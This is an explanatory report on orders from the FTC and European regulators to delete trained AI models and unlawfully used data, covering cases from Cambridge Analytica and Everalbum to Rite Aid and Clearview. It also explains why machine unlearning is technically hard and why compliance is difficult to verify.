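# Algorithmic Disgorgement: Orders to Delete AI Models and Whether Compliance Can Be Verified

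## What a model deletion order is

A model deletion order is an order from a regulator or a court to destroy a trained machine learning model as well as the data used to train it. Many lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. It applies when a company has built a model with data that it obtained or used unlawfully. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that protects consumers and competition, introduced it in 2019 in a case against the data firm Cambridge Analytica. *The Deletion Remedy*, by the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend (2025), reports that the State of Texas and private plaintiffs such as the New York Times have since asked courts for it too.

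In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement with Everalbum, a California company whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. Everalbum had to delete both the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts and the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. An order like this raises the questions of what the regulator demanded, how anyone checked that the company had complied, and whether the company could have kept its model and made it "unlearn" the photos instead.

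### What training leaves behind

The usual kind of model today is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a number called a weight, and together the weights determine the model's output for any input. Training sets the weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard procedure. A program first gives every weight a random value. It then draws an example from the training data, measures how far the model's output is from the right answer, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for every example in the dataset, and usually goes through the whole dataset many times.

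Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. The developer pays for training to get this file. Wilf-Townsend cites estimates that it cost $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, two models long since superseded. Anyone who has the weights can largely reproduce what the model does without training anything.

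The model does not use its training data when it runs. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, the model's weights would not have changed, and it would have recognized faces as well as before. The company could also have kept selling it. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment*, Everalbum had already used the technology in the face recognition services it offered to businesses under the name Paravision.

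Deleting the dataset doesn't always put the data out of reach, either. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT, some containing names and addresses. The European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent application of EU data protection law, holds that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. It leaves regulators to decide case by case whether a given model has this problem (EDPB 2024). A model that never repeats a record can still use what it learned to draw inferences about people, including people who were not in the data. The law professor Tiffany Li calls this lasting effect an "algorithmic shadow", a term Wilf-Townsend also uses.

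Developers rarely keep only the finished weights. They also save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. A photo influences only the checkpoints saved after it entered the training run. Developers also make derived models, either by training finished weights further on new data or by training a new model on an existing model's outputs, such as synthetic images. A model trained on outputs has never processed the original photos, but the photos influenced the outputs it learned from, and deleting the model that produced those outputs doesn't stop it from working.

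The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum defines a face embedding as data, "such as a numeric vector", derived from an image of a person's face. A face recognition system turns each face into such a list of numbers and matches faces by comparing the lists, since two photos of the same person should give similar ones. An embedding is therefore data about one person, while the model computes embeddings for everybody. The order dealt with photos, embeddings and models in separate clauses.

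### Why a record is hard to take out

If the trouble is a few bad records, the natural thought is to remove their influence and keep the rest. For some models this is easy. Suppose the "model" is nothing more than the average m of n numbers. To take out one number x, compute

(nm − x) / (n − 1).

The average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 30 is 10. Removing the 30 gives (5 × 10 − 30) / 4 = 5, the same average as if the 30 had never been included. Someone who has erased the 30 and kept only the average can't do this calculation, because they don't know what to subtract.

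A few real systems work on this principle. *AI Model Disgorgement* (Achille, Kearns and colleagues, 2023), a survey by researchers at Amazon's cloud business, describes a classifier that relies on the average embedding of its training examples. The operator can remove an example without retraining by subtracting its embedding from the average. The classifier is less accurate than an unrestricted model would be.

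An ordinary neural network has no such formula, and a toy model with a single weight shows why. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it halfway towards the next number in the data. If the data is 8 and then 4, the weight moves to 4 and stays there. The 8 raised the weight by 4, so subtracting that change to remove the 8 gives 0. But training on the 4 alone would have given 2. Subtraction gives the wrong answer because the second step depended on where the first had left the weight. The order of the data also matters, since the weight ends at 5 if the 4 comes before the 8.

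With one weight and two numbers, anyone can work out the correction by hand. But a large network trains on examples in random order, and each update depends on all the earlier ones. Bourtoule and colleagues knew of no efficient way to measure a single record's contribution to the finished weights, except in models whose training has a unique closed-form solution. These include simple linear classifiers, which are more like the average than like a large network.

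The remaining option is to train again without the record. A developer who kept a checkpoint from just before the record was first used can restart from there, but otherwise has to start over from random weights. Researchers call the records whose influence should be removed the forget set. A model trained from the start without them is the retrained reference model. It is the standard for judging removal, so a faster method succeeds to the extent that its result resembles what retraining would have produced.

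Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data end with different weights, and there is no single retrained model for the result to resemble. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore define removal as successful when the models that can result from training on all the data and then removing a record have the same distribution as those that can result from training without that record. They also conclude that comparing two models' weights does not show whether their training data differed, which matters for anyone who hopes to check compliance by inspecting a model file. The same data can produce different weights, and different data can produce the same weights.

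A looser test compares the two models' behaviour. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) requires that their predictions differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, on average over a set of test inputs. Even this standard is hard to meet for language models, which developers train in stages. Yu and colleagues trained copies of the same models on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied an identical removal procedure to each. The copies diverged within a few steps. Developers cannot rely on a procedure that uses only the forget set, without information about the training order, to bring every copy to the retrained target.

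Retraining avoids this difficulty, but it is expensive. Achille and colleagues do not think it viable to retrain the largest networks after every request. They add that the new model may behave differently enough to disrupt the software that companies have built around the old one. A company that retrains from scratch has to delete its model and pay to train another, which is why there is interest in unlearning methods that alter the finished model instead.

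### Who can order deletion, and on what grounds

The FTC's main legal tool is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. FTC (2025), an overview of the agency's powers, defines a practice as deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably. It defines a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

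The FTC accused Everalbum of deceiving users about how it handled their photos. It alleged that the company told users in a July 2018 help article that face recognition was off unless they turned it on. For most users it was on by default, and they had no setting to turn it off until April 2019. Everalbum also allegedly promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, then kept them indefinitely. The United States has no comprehensive privacy law, only laws for particular sectors and states, so regulators often bring privacy cases over broken promises.

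The case ended, as nearly all FTC privacy cases do, in a consent order, which is a binding settlement between an agency and a company, usually without any admission of wrongdoing. In the agreement, Everalbum "neither admits nor denies" the allegations and gives up the right to challenge the order in court. The commissioners voted 5–0 to accept the agreement and opened it to public comment. After receiving two comments, the FTC voted 4–0 to make the settlement final. From then on, the order had the force of law for Everalbum's future conduct, with a civil penalty at the time of up to $43,280 for each violation. The FTC has to sue in federal court to obtain that penalty. In some other model deletion cases, a federal judge entered the settlement terms as a court order.

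Settling avoids a trial but leaves the law undeveloped. The complaint contains allegations, not findings, and a company that waives review doesn't challenge the FTC's power to make it destroy a model. Nobody had challenged that power as of 2025, when Wilf-Townsend found no court ruling, statute or regulation that specifies when model deletion is appropriate.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for processing personal data, so a company can break the law without misleading anybody. If a national data protection regulator finds that a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says the regulator may fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is not possible, the regulator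 may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Any such measure must be proportionate. The regulator may weigh the risk to the people concerned, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the company could remedy the infringement with a retrained model, which computer scientists also use as a standard.

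### Disgorgement or deletion

In its ordinary legal sense, disgorgement requires a wrongdoer to hand over the profit that came from the wrong, usually measured as net profit. If a company makes a net profit of $10 million from a product and a tenth of that comes from unlawful conduct, the company must hand over $1 million.

FTC officials applied the idea to models. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said that the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and another commissioner, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, argued that companies which collect data illegally should not profit from any algorithm they develop with it. The analogy is good when a model gets most of its value from the unlawful data, which Wilf-Townsend thinks was probably true of Everalbum. It is poor in other cases, because a typical order covers any model built "in whole or in part" with the data, and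 so takes the entire model however little the data contributed to its value. The company also destroys the model instead of handing over any proceeds. This poor fit with disgorgement is Wilf-Townsend's main reason for preferring the term "model deletion". A smaller reason is that "algorithm" also covers the training procedure, whereas these orders are aimed at what the training produces.

Usage has also been moving toward "model deletion". *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (Hutson and Winters, 2022) had "Algorithmic Disgorgement" in its subtitle as a draft and "Model Deletion" when it was published in 2024. The FTC also used "model deletion" in a 2024 press release.

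The choice of name has some legal significance. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency seek injunctions in court, does not let it recover past profits. If deleting a model were disgorgement, that ruling might apply to it. Wilf-Townsend argues that it does not, because model deletion involves no money and prevents future use of the model. Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article in the online law journal Jotwell, suspects that the FTC came to use model deletion more often partly to replace the monetary remedies it had lost.

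Another legal scholar, Christina Lee, keeps the older name but doubts that it describes a single kind of order. Some orders respond to how a company got its training data, and the language of ill-gotten gains fits these. Others respond to the harm a model does in use, and Lee likens them to recalls of dangerous products. The FTC's 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had elements of both, since the agency objected both to how the company had gathered customers' images and to its unfair use of face recognition on them.

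## What the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered since 2019

The FTC has no standard model deletion clause. Its lawyers draft one for each case, and a difference of a few words can determine whether an order covers a model. The table compares six orders, arranged chronologically by when the agency brought each case. The last column lists what each clause required the company to do about third parties that had received the data or models.

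| Order | Alleged wrong | Models to destroy | Days allowed | Duty towards recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Deceiving Facebook users about an app's data collection | Any algorithm or equation that originated even partly from the app's data | 10 | Name them to the FTC |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misleading users about face recognition and the deletion of photos | Any model developed even partly with Ever users' biometric data | 90 | None |
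| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Collecting children's data without proper notice to parents or their consent | Any model developed even partly with children's data from the Kurbo program | 90 | None |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collecting children's data without valid consent, and leaving compliance to schools | Any model developed even partly with children's data that lacked parental consent or school authorization | 90 | None |
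| Ring (2023) | Deceptive and unfair handling of home security video | Models that Ring can reasonably identify as developed from staff annotation of recordings made before March 2018 | 90, unless deletion is infeasible | None |
| Rite Aid (2023–24) | Using face recognition on shoppers without reasonable safeguards | Any model derived even partly from images used or collected in running the system | 45 | Within 60 days, tell them to delete and demand written confirmation |

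### From "algorithms or equations" to "Affected Work Product"

Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm, obtained information about Facebook users through GSRApp, a personality quiz that began running on Facebook in May 2014. FTC staff accused the firm of deceiving users about what the app collected. The Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica* reports that the firm filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not respond to the complaint or the motion for judgment. The FTC therefore issued its *Final Order* of November 25, 2019 on an unopposed motion, whereas the companies in the later cases negotiated their terms.

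Cambridge Analytica had to destroy the app's data and everything it had made even partly from that data, "including any algorithms or equations". The FTC had used similar wording four months earlier, in July 2019, when it announced settlements with Alexander Nix, the firm's former chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the app. Both men had to delete the data and, in the FTC's summary, any "related work product". The commissioners accepted those settlements 5–0. Joseph Simons, a Republican, was chairman at the time and also when the agency announced the Everalbum settlement.

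The order took effect 60 days after the FTC served it. The firm then had 10 days to delete and 30 days to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. If a government agency, such as the UK's data protection regulator, was holding the data, the 10 days would begin when the agency returned it. The firm also had to give the FTC the name, address and phone number of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything derived from it, but it didn't have to ask them to delete their copies.

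The Cambridge Analytica order required the firm to let the FTC inventory and copy any computer equipment containing information about the firm's role and assets, and to supply the passwords. The Everalbum order has no equivalent provision, but it allows the agency to demand records and further sworn reports and to interview staff who agree to talk.

The Everalbum order introduced the term "Affected Work Product", which several later orders reused. The FTC's agreement with the company defines it as any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from users of the Ever app. Biometric information includes an ordinary photo of an identifiable person's face.

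The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled some users about face recognition and had kept the photos of others after they deactivated their accounts. But the model clause covers data from every Ever user, including anyone who had knowingly turned face recognition on.

The order also treated consent differently for data and for models. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy the face embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to their creation, so it could ask people for permission and keep the embeddings of those who gave it. The model clause has no such option, so Everalbum would have had to destroy the models even if every user had agreed. This makes more sense if the FTC aimed to take away what the company had gained, which is how Commissioner Chopra described the order, than if it aimed only to remove data that people had never agreed to share.

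Everalbum was free to build a replacement. Before training a new face recognition model on a user's biometric data, it has to tell that user, in a notice separate from its privacy policy, all the purposes it will use the data for, and get the user's express consent. The rule exempts products offered only to users outside the United States.

The definition is less clear about derived models. If Everalbum had trained a second model purely on synthetic faces generated by the first, the FTC could have argued that the company still developed the second model "in part" with users' photos. The Cambridge Analytica wording, which covers whatever "originated" in part from the data, would apply to such a model more easily.

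Everalbum also had no duty to trace copies of its models. The order binds the company, its successors, its staff, and people who act in concert with it and have actual notice of the order. A business that had only bought face recognition from Paravision, the company's other trading name, would not clearly fall into any of these groups. Everalbum did not have to tell the FTC or anyone else who had received the models, so its order is weaker in this respect than the one against Cambridge Analytica.

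Like most of the later orders, Everalbum's allowed for legal holds. The company could keep a model while a government agency requested it or a court needed it as evidence. If it did, it had to describe what it was keeping and the legal basis for keeping it. Within 30 days after the obligation to keep the model ended, it had to swear that it had deleted it.

### Children's data

The next two cases arose under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. In March 2022 the FTC and the Department of Justice settled with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo over a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*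 identifies the settlement as the first in a COPPA case to require model deletion.

The law firm Wiley Rein's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022) describes allegations that the companies' app collected names, email addresses, height, weight, food intake and activity without verifiable parental consent. For some time the companies allegedly gave parents no notice, and later they buried it in a string of hyperlinks. They allegedly kept the information indefinitely at first, then for three years even if the child stopped using the account. They agreed to pay $1.5 million and, within 30 days, to destroy the data from any account whose holder had not by then received proper notice and given parental consent. They had 90 days to destroy the models.

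FTC officials described the model clause as narrower than it is. The FTC's announcement refers to work product that used data "illegally collected from children". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc* quotes Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, as saying that the companies must delete "ill-gotten data" and destroy any algorithms derived from it. But the definition that Wiley Rein quotes covers models built with personal information collected from children through the Kurbo program, whether or not the companies had collected it illegally. Even if some parents had properly consented, the companies would have had to destroy a model trained only on those children's data.

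The Edmodo order closed that gap a year later. Edmodo ran an online platform where teachers created virtual classrooms. The government alleged that it had collected children's data without parental consent and kept it longer than necessary. It also alleged that Edmodo had unfairly left schools and teachers to comply with COPPA on its behalf without giving them enough information to do so. The proposed order, filed in May 2023 with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023), limits Affected Work Product to models built with children's data that Edmodo collected "without Verifiable Parental Consent or School Authorization", so the company could keep a model trained entirely on properly authorized data.

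Edmodo had 60 days to obtain permission from parents or schools and could keep the records of every account for which it did. If a parent agreed in July 2023, for example, the company could keep the child's records from 2021 but probably not a model trained on them, because the order's definition of parental consent, read literally, covers only consent obtained before the data was collected.

Edmodo also had to report more about the data than about the models. It had to describe under oath how it had sought permission, and to count the accounts that had consented, refused or not replied. It had to confirm the deletion of the models in one sworn statement, but the order did not require it to list the models it had owned or explain how it had decided which ones were covered.

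### Ring's exceptions

Ring, an Amazon subsidiary that makes home security cameras, got the most heavily qualified deletion clause of the six. The government accused it of deceptive and unfair practices involving the privacy and security of customers' videos. In May 2023 the FTC announced that Ring would have to delete "data, models, and algorithms derived from videos it unlawfully reviewed". The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), which a federal court entered on June 16, contains several limits that were not in the announcement.

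The order covers only recordings that Ring collected before March 1, 2018 and that its employees or contractors reviewed and annotated for research and development. Amazon had bought Ring in February 2018. Annotators watch videos and label what is in them, which is commonly done to prepare training data. The order excludes recordings that users had made public or had given to Ring for research with their express consent. Because the definition refers to models developed "from review and annotation", it also seems to exclude models trained on unlabelled video.

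The Ring order also covered only models that Ring had identified, or could reasonably identify, as built from this material. Coverage under the Everalbum definition depends on how the company built the model, while coverage under Ring's also depends on whether the company can still determine how it was built. The word "reasonably" means that Ring can't avoid this requirement simply by refusing to look, but a company that kept poor records of its training data would still have fewer models to destroy than one that kept good records.

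The last exception applies where deletion is "technically infeasible". Ring's chief executive had 90 days to identify any such model, swear that the company couldn't delete it, and give a reasonable explanation. The order doesn't define the phrase or give an example. Erasing a file from a company's own servers is seldom infeasible, so the exception may have been meant for models already distributed outside the company, such as software on cameras in customers' homes.

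The FTC took a different approach to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in a case it announced together with Ring's. It required Amazon to delete inactive child profiles, along with voice, location and children's data that users had already asked it to remove. According to WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon’s Alexa and Ring Divisions* (2023), Amazon may not use any of that data to create or improve models. This rule limits future training but does not address what a model had learned from the recordings before Amazon deleted them.

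### Rite Aid and the recipients

In a change from earlier cases, the FTC tied deletion in the Rite Aid case to how the company had used a system, and required the company to contact outsiders. Rite Aid had installed face recognition in some of its stores to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. Cameras captured everyone who entered, and software from two vendors compared their faces with a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest". When the software found a supposed match, it sent an alert to employees' phones. Employees responded by following customers, searching them, ordering them out or calling the police.

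According to the complaint, FTC (2023), Rite Aid's face recognition system often picked out the wrong person. Over five days, one database entry produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, including hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles. Employees also called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to an image they described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not.

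The failures that the FTC listed all concern how Rite Aid ran the system. The company did not assess the risks of misidentification, test the software before using it, keep out low-quality images, train its staff properly, or monitor the error rate. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid hid the technology from customers and generally kept database images indefinitely. These allegations give some support to Christina Lee's view that the order also responded to how the company had gathered the images, but the FTC's complaint presents false matches and their consequences as the main injury.

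Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on face recognition, which might have been the whole remedy if the FTC had aimed only at misuse. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, in the version the agency proposed in December 2023, also gave Rite Aid 45 days to delete all photos and videos of consumers that it had "used or collected" in operating the system, together with any data, models or algorithms derived from them in whole or in part. Everalbum had twice as long to delete its models. Because the order covered images Rite Aid had "used", the company also had to delete database images it had taken from police notices and media reports, even if nobody objected to how it had obtained them.

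"Derived" is also broader than Everalbum's "developed ... using". It applies to data as well as models, so it covers face embeddings. It would also more naturally cover a second-generation model, if anyone had trained one on outputs from a model built with the shoppers' images.

Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify every third party, other than government entities, that had received the images or anything derived from them. It had to send each one the complaint and the order, and state in writing that the FTC alleged unfair use of the images. It then had to instruct each recipient to delete all of this material, including derived models, and to confirm the deletion in writing. Rite Aid had to send the FTC a copy of each instruction, and forward any reply within 10 days of receiving it.

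This duty made sense because the vendors had operated the technology for Rite Aid and could well have held copies. However, Rite Aid only had to demand confirmation, not obtain it, and the clause sets out no consequence for a vendor that ignored the demand. Police departments could keep whatever they had received. Still, the FTC would have a list of recipients, which it lacked for Everalbum's customers, and would know which recipients had failed to answer.

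The FTC did not soften the deletion clause in its final *Decision and Order* against Rite Aid. The clause matches the December 2023 text except for a file number added to the subject line that Rite Aid had to use when writing to the agency. Rite Aid had been under an FTC data-security order since 2010, and the 2023 complaint also accused it of violating that order. On February 26, 2024, a federal judge entered a settlement in which Rite Aid agreed to let the agency reopen the 2010 case. In its March 5 *Decision*, the FTC "modified" the 2010 order by replacing it with the new one.

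The Rite Aid order accepts a sworn statement from the company as proof that it deleted its own images and models. The same order is stricter about information security. Rite Aid must hire an independent assessor to review its security program for 20 years, and the assessor may not rely primarily on "assertions or attestations" by management.

### Browsing histories and location data

In 2024 the FTC applied the remedy to companies that traded in data about people's movements and web browsing. One was Avast, an antivirus software company that had promised customers its products would protect their privacy by blocking third-party tracking. The FTC alleged that Avast collected customers' browsing histories and stored them indefinitely. Avast then sold them in re-identifiable form to more than 100 third parties through a subsidiary called Jumpshot. The company had to delete the browsing data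 it had transferred to Jumpshot, along with products or algorithms derived from that data. The FTC listed this requirement under the heading "Data and Model Deletion" when it announced the proposed terms in February 2024.

"Products" is a broader term than "models". A data broker may sell a list of people who seem to be pregnant or in debt, and can compile it without machine learning. The earlier definitions referred to models or algorithms, so they might not have covered such a list.

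X-Mode, a location data broker that had renamed itself Outlogic, accepted similar terms the same year. The agency accused it of selling precise location data that could reveal visits to sensitive places. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces Proposed Consent Orders Related to Location Data*, the company could keep its old data if it obtained consumers' consent or removed whatever made the data identifiable or sensitive. It also had to destroy models, algorithms and derived data created from the location data. As with Everalbum's embeddings, the company could keep the data by correcting the problem, but the article mentions no such option for the models.

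Another 2024 order, against the advertising company InMarket, combined deletion with a ban on sales. InMarket collected location data through its own apps and through code it supplied to other developers. The FTC alleged that InMarket had not clearly told people it would combine this data with other information to target advertising. The company had to delete the location data and any products made from it, unless it obtained consumers' consent or made the data de-identified or non-sensitive. The order also bars it from selling or licensing products that categorize or target people based on sensitive location data. Such a ban stops a company from earning money from a product even if a copy remains on its servers, but only if the company complies.

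### Which orders reached a working model

Of these companies, Everalbum most clearly had to give up a known model in commercial use, the face recognition it sold as Paravision. The order therefore had a real effect on the company, although Everalbum could train a replacement on other data.

The Ring order describes videos that staff had labelled for research and development, which suggests that at least one algorithm was developed from them. But neither the definition nor the deletion clause names a model, so Ring has to work out which ones are affected. The cut-off date also meant that any affected model originated in material more than five years old. Ring may well have replaced such models by 2023 in the normal course of business.

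Rite Aid had operated a working system, but its vendors supplied the models. According to the complaint, Rite Aid provided photos for the software to compare with faces in its stores. A model can make such comparisons without training on the photos. Unless a vendor had also trained on Rite Aid's images, the order would have emptied the database and left the vendor's model intact. Rite Aid said in a statement carried by Healthcare Finance News that it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating.

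In the other cases the clause looks more like a precaution. Cambridge Analytica had been bankrupt for over a year when the FTC issued its order. Edmodo, according to the law firm Willkie, suspended its US operations during the FTC's investigation, and the government suspended its $6 million penalty because the company could not pay. The charges in Edmodo's settlement concern consent and data retention and do not mention a model. The same is true of the Kurbo allegations as Wiley Rein describes them. Avast closed Jumpshot in January 2020, according to its sister brand AVG's *Information Regarding Avast’s Settlement with the FTC*. The settlement became final more than four years later.

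A precautionary clause can still be useful, because an investigator may not know everything a company has built, and a bankrupt firm's algorithms can pass to a buyer. The clause is also easy for the FTC to include, and a company with no affected model has no reason to resist it. The number of model deletion orders is therefore weak evidence of how many models companies have destroyed, or of whether a company with a valuable model at stake would agree to such terms. None of these cases involved a large general-purpose model of the kind that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

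### The FTC since 2025

FTC orders of this type usually last for 20 years, but the commissioners can reopen them, as they did with Rite Aid's. In December 2025 they entirely lifted an order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The order had barred Rytr from offering a service that generates consumer reviews, but had not required it to delete a model. The decision followed the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for reviewing existing FTC orders and changing any that unduly burden AI innovation.

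A review of that kind could in principle extend to model deletion orders. It would do little for a company that has already complied, because lifting the order would not restore the deleted weights. The company could train the model again, but only if it could lawfully use the data. The change in attitude matters more for future cases. Mark Meador, a current commissioner, has said that such deletions are viewed as "more extreme measures".

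In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating service OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, over user photos passed to Clarifai, an AI company. If one company supplies photos and another trains a model on them, applying a clause like Everalbum's to the supplier would not require anyone to delete the model. A clause like Rite Aid's would at least require the supplier to tell the recipient to delete its models, and to report the recipient's response to the FTC.

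The agency still imposes strict terms in privacy cases. In May 2026 it finalized a settlement that bars the data broker Kochava and a subsidiary from selling or sharing sensitive location data unless the consumer consents and the data serves a purpose the consumer asked for. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that consent does not count if the company obtained it through an interface that undermines the user's choice. The Rite Aid order, which the FTC issued under Khan, has the same exclusion in its definition of consent.

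## What European regulators have ordered, and whether a model holds personal data

The FTC has ordered companies to delete models as well as data. European data protection authorities have ordered companies to stop processing personal data or to delete it, but none of the decisions in the table requires a company to destroy a trained model. No other European authority appears to have required this either, although the EDPB says that national authorities have the power to do so.

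| Case | Stop processing | Delete data | Destroy a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearview AI, Italy (February 2022) | Yes | Data on people in Italy, including biometric data | No |
| Clearview AI, UK (May 2022) | Yes | Data on UK residents | No |
| Clearview AI, Greece (July 2022) | Yes | Data on people in Greece | No |
| Clearview AI, France (October 2022) | Yes, unless it has a legal basis | All personal data on people in France | No |
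| Clearview AI, Netherlands (May 2024) | Yes, unless it has a legal basis | Data already processed | No |
| ChatGPT, Italy (2023 and 2024) | Temporarily | Only on request, where OpenAI could not correct an error | No |
| Replika, Italy (2023 and 2025) | Yes, for users in Italy | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Italy (January 2025) | Yes, for users in Italy | No | No |
| Grok, Ireland (2024) | X agreed to stop using certain posts for training | Not in the announced terms | Not in the announced terms |

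A company can obey an order to stop processing personal data and still keep all its files. An order to delete personal data applies to photos, messages and face embeddings, but it applies to a model only if the model's weights are also personal data. Regulators and courts disagree about whether weights are personal data. If they are, an order to delete "all the personal data" might cover the model without mentioning it.

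### Clearview's database

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells police forces a search engine for faces. The Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), a summary of the Dutch decision, describes how the search engine works. Clearview has collected more than 30 billion photos from public sources such as social media, news sites and mugshots. When a customer uploads a photo of someone, the system compares face embeddings and returns the matching photos, with information that helps identify the person.

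Clearview therefore has photos, embeddings, and a model that computes the embeddings. The European orders cover the photos and the embeddings. Italy banned further processing and ordered Clearview to erase the data, "including biometric data", that its face recognition system held on people in Italy, according to the EDPB's notice *Facial recognition*. Greece fined the company €20 million, imposed a similar ban, and ordered it to delete the personal data it had collected on people in Greece, according to the EDPB's *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros*.

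In *Deliberation of the restricted committee no SAN-2022-019* (2022), the CNIL, the French data protection authority, held that a photo remains personal data after someone puts it online. The CNIL reasoned that people who post photos can expect strangers to look at them occasionally, but not to feed them into face recognition software. Clearview had not asked for consent. The CNIL found that the company could not rely on its "legitimate interests" either, because that legal basis requires weighing a company's interests against people's rights, and the intrusion outweighed Clearview's commercial interest.

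The CNIL fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting and processing data on people in France without a legal basis. Clearview also had to delete all the personal data it held on them, after answering any pending access requests. The CNIL treats a face template as sensitive biometric data, so Clearview would have to delete the embeddings along with the photos. It could keep the model, which would still compute embeddings for new faces. Everalbum, by contrast, had to delete its models under its FTC order.

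The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million. It also ordered the company to stop the unlawful processing and delete the data already processed, inform the people concerned, answer their requests for access, and appoint a representative in the EU (PwC Legal, *The Dutch Data Protection Authority strikes again*, 2024).

National limits on these orders are hard to apply because a photo from a public website often doesn't show where its subject lives. To delete only the people in France, Clearview would have to infer each person's location from the web page or other information attached to the photo, and it would miss some people in France and delete some who live elsewhere. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company has argued in the UK proceedings that a data deletion order could end its business. Losing the database could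 damage a face search engine more than losing the model, since a company can replace a face recognition model more easily than 30 billion photos.

### Clearview's compliance

The French case has the fullest record of how Clearview responded. The CNIL's chair first ordered the company to comply in November 2021. Clearview didn't answer the order or the reminders in March and April 2022. It had answered only a small part of an audit questionnaire, and it submitted no defence before the CNIL fined it in October 2022.

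The October order gave Clearview two months to comply and send proof, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after that. Clearview sent no proof. In April 2023, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* notice on the French case, the CNIL imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million, equal to 52 days at the daily rate. Because Clearview had to prove compliance, the CNIL could penalize it for failing to do so without first showing that the photos were still on its servers.

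The Dutch authority found in 2024 that Clearview had knowingly continued despite sanctions in other countries. PwC Legal reports that the company had done nothing to comply with the GDPR after investigations and fines in Germany, Italy, the UK, Greece, France and Austria. There is no public evidence that Clearview has deleted Europeans' data in response to any of these orders.

Clearview denies that European regulators have authority over it. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, said the Dutch decision is "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). Clearview never lodged an objection, and the Dutch authority says the company therefore cannot appeal.

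Mulcaire has a point about enforcement, because Clearview has no branch or subsidiary in the European Economic Area, so authorities there have little to search or seize. Courts in the United States traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. A daily penalty puts much less pressure on a company with no European bank account or customers than on one that has either.

Regulators have therefore looked for others to pressure. The Dutch authority warned that Dutch organizations would break the law if they used Clearview. It also considered penalizing the company's directors personally, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Directors who might be arrested when they travel to Europe have a reason to comply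 even if the company doesn't pay its fines.

Clearview did defend itself in the UK, where the Information Commissioner had fined it £7.5 million. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal ruled that the Commissioner lacked jurisdiction. It accepted that data protection law could apply to a company based abroad, but held that Clearview's activities fell outside the law's subject matter, as 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains. The ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reports that the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, holding that Clearview's processing relates to monitoring UK residents' behaviour and that serving foreign police and government agencies doesn't exempt the company.

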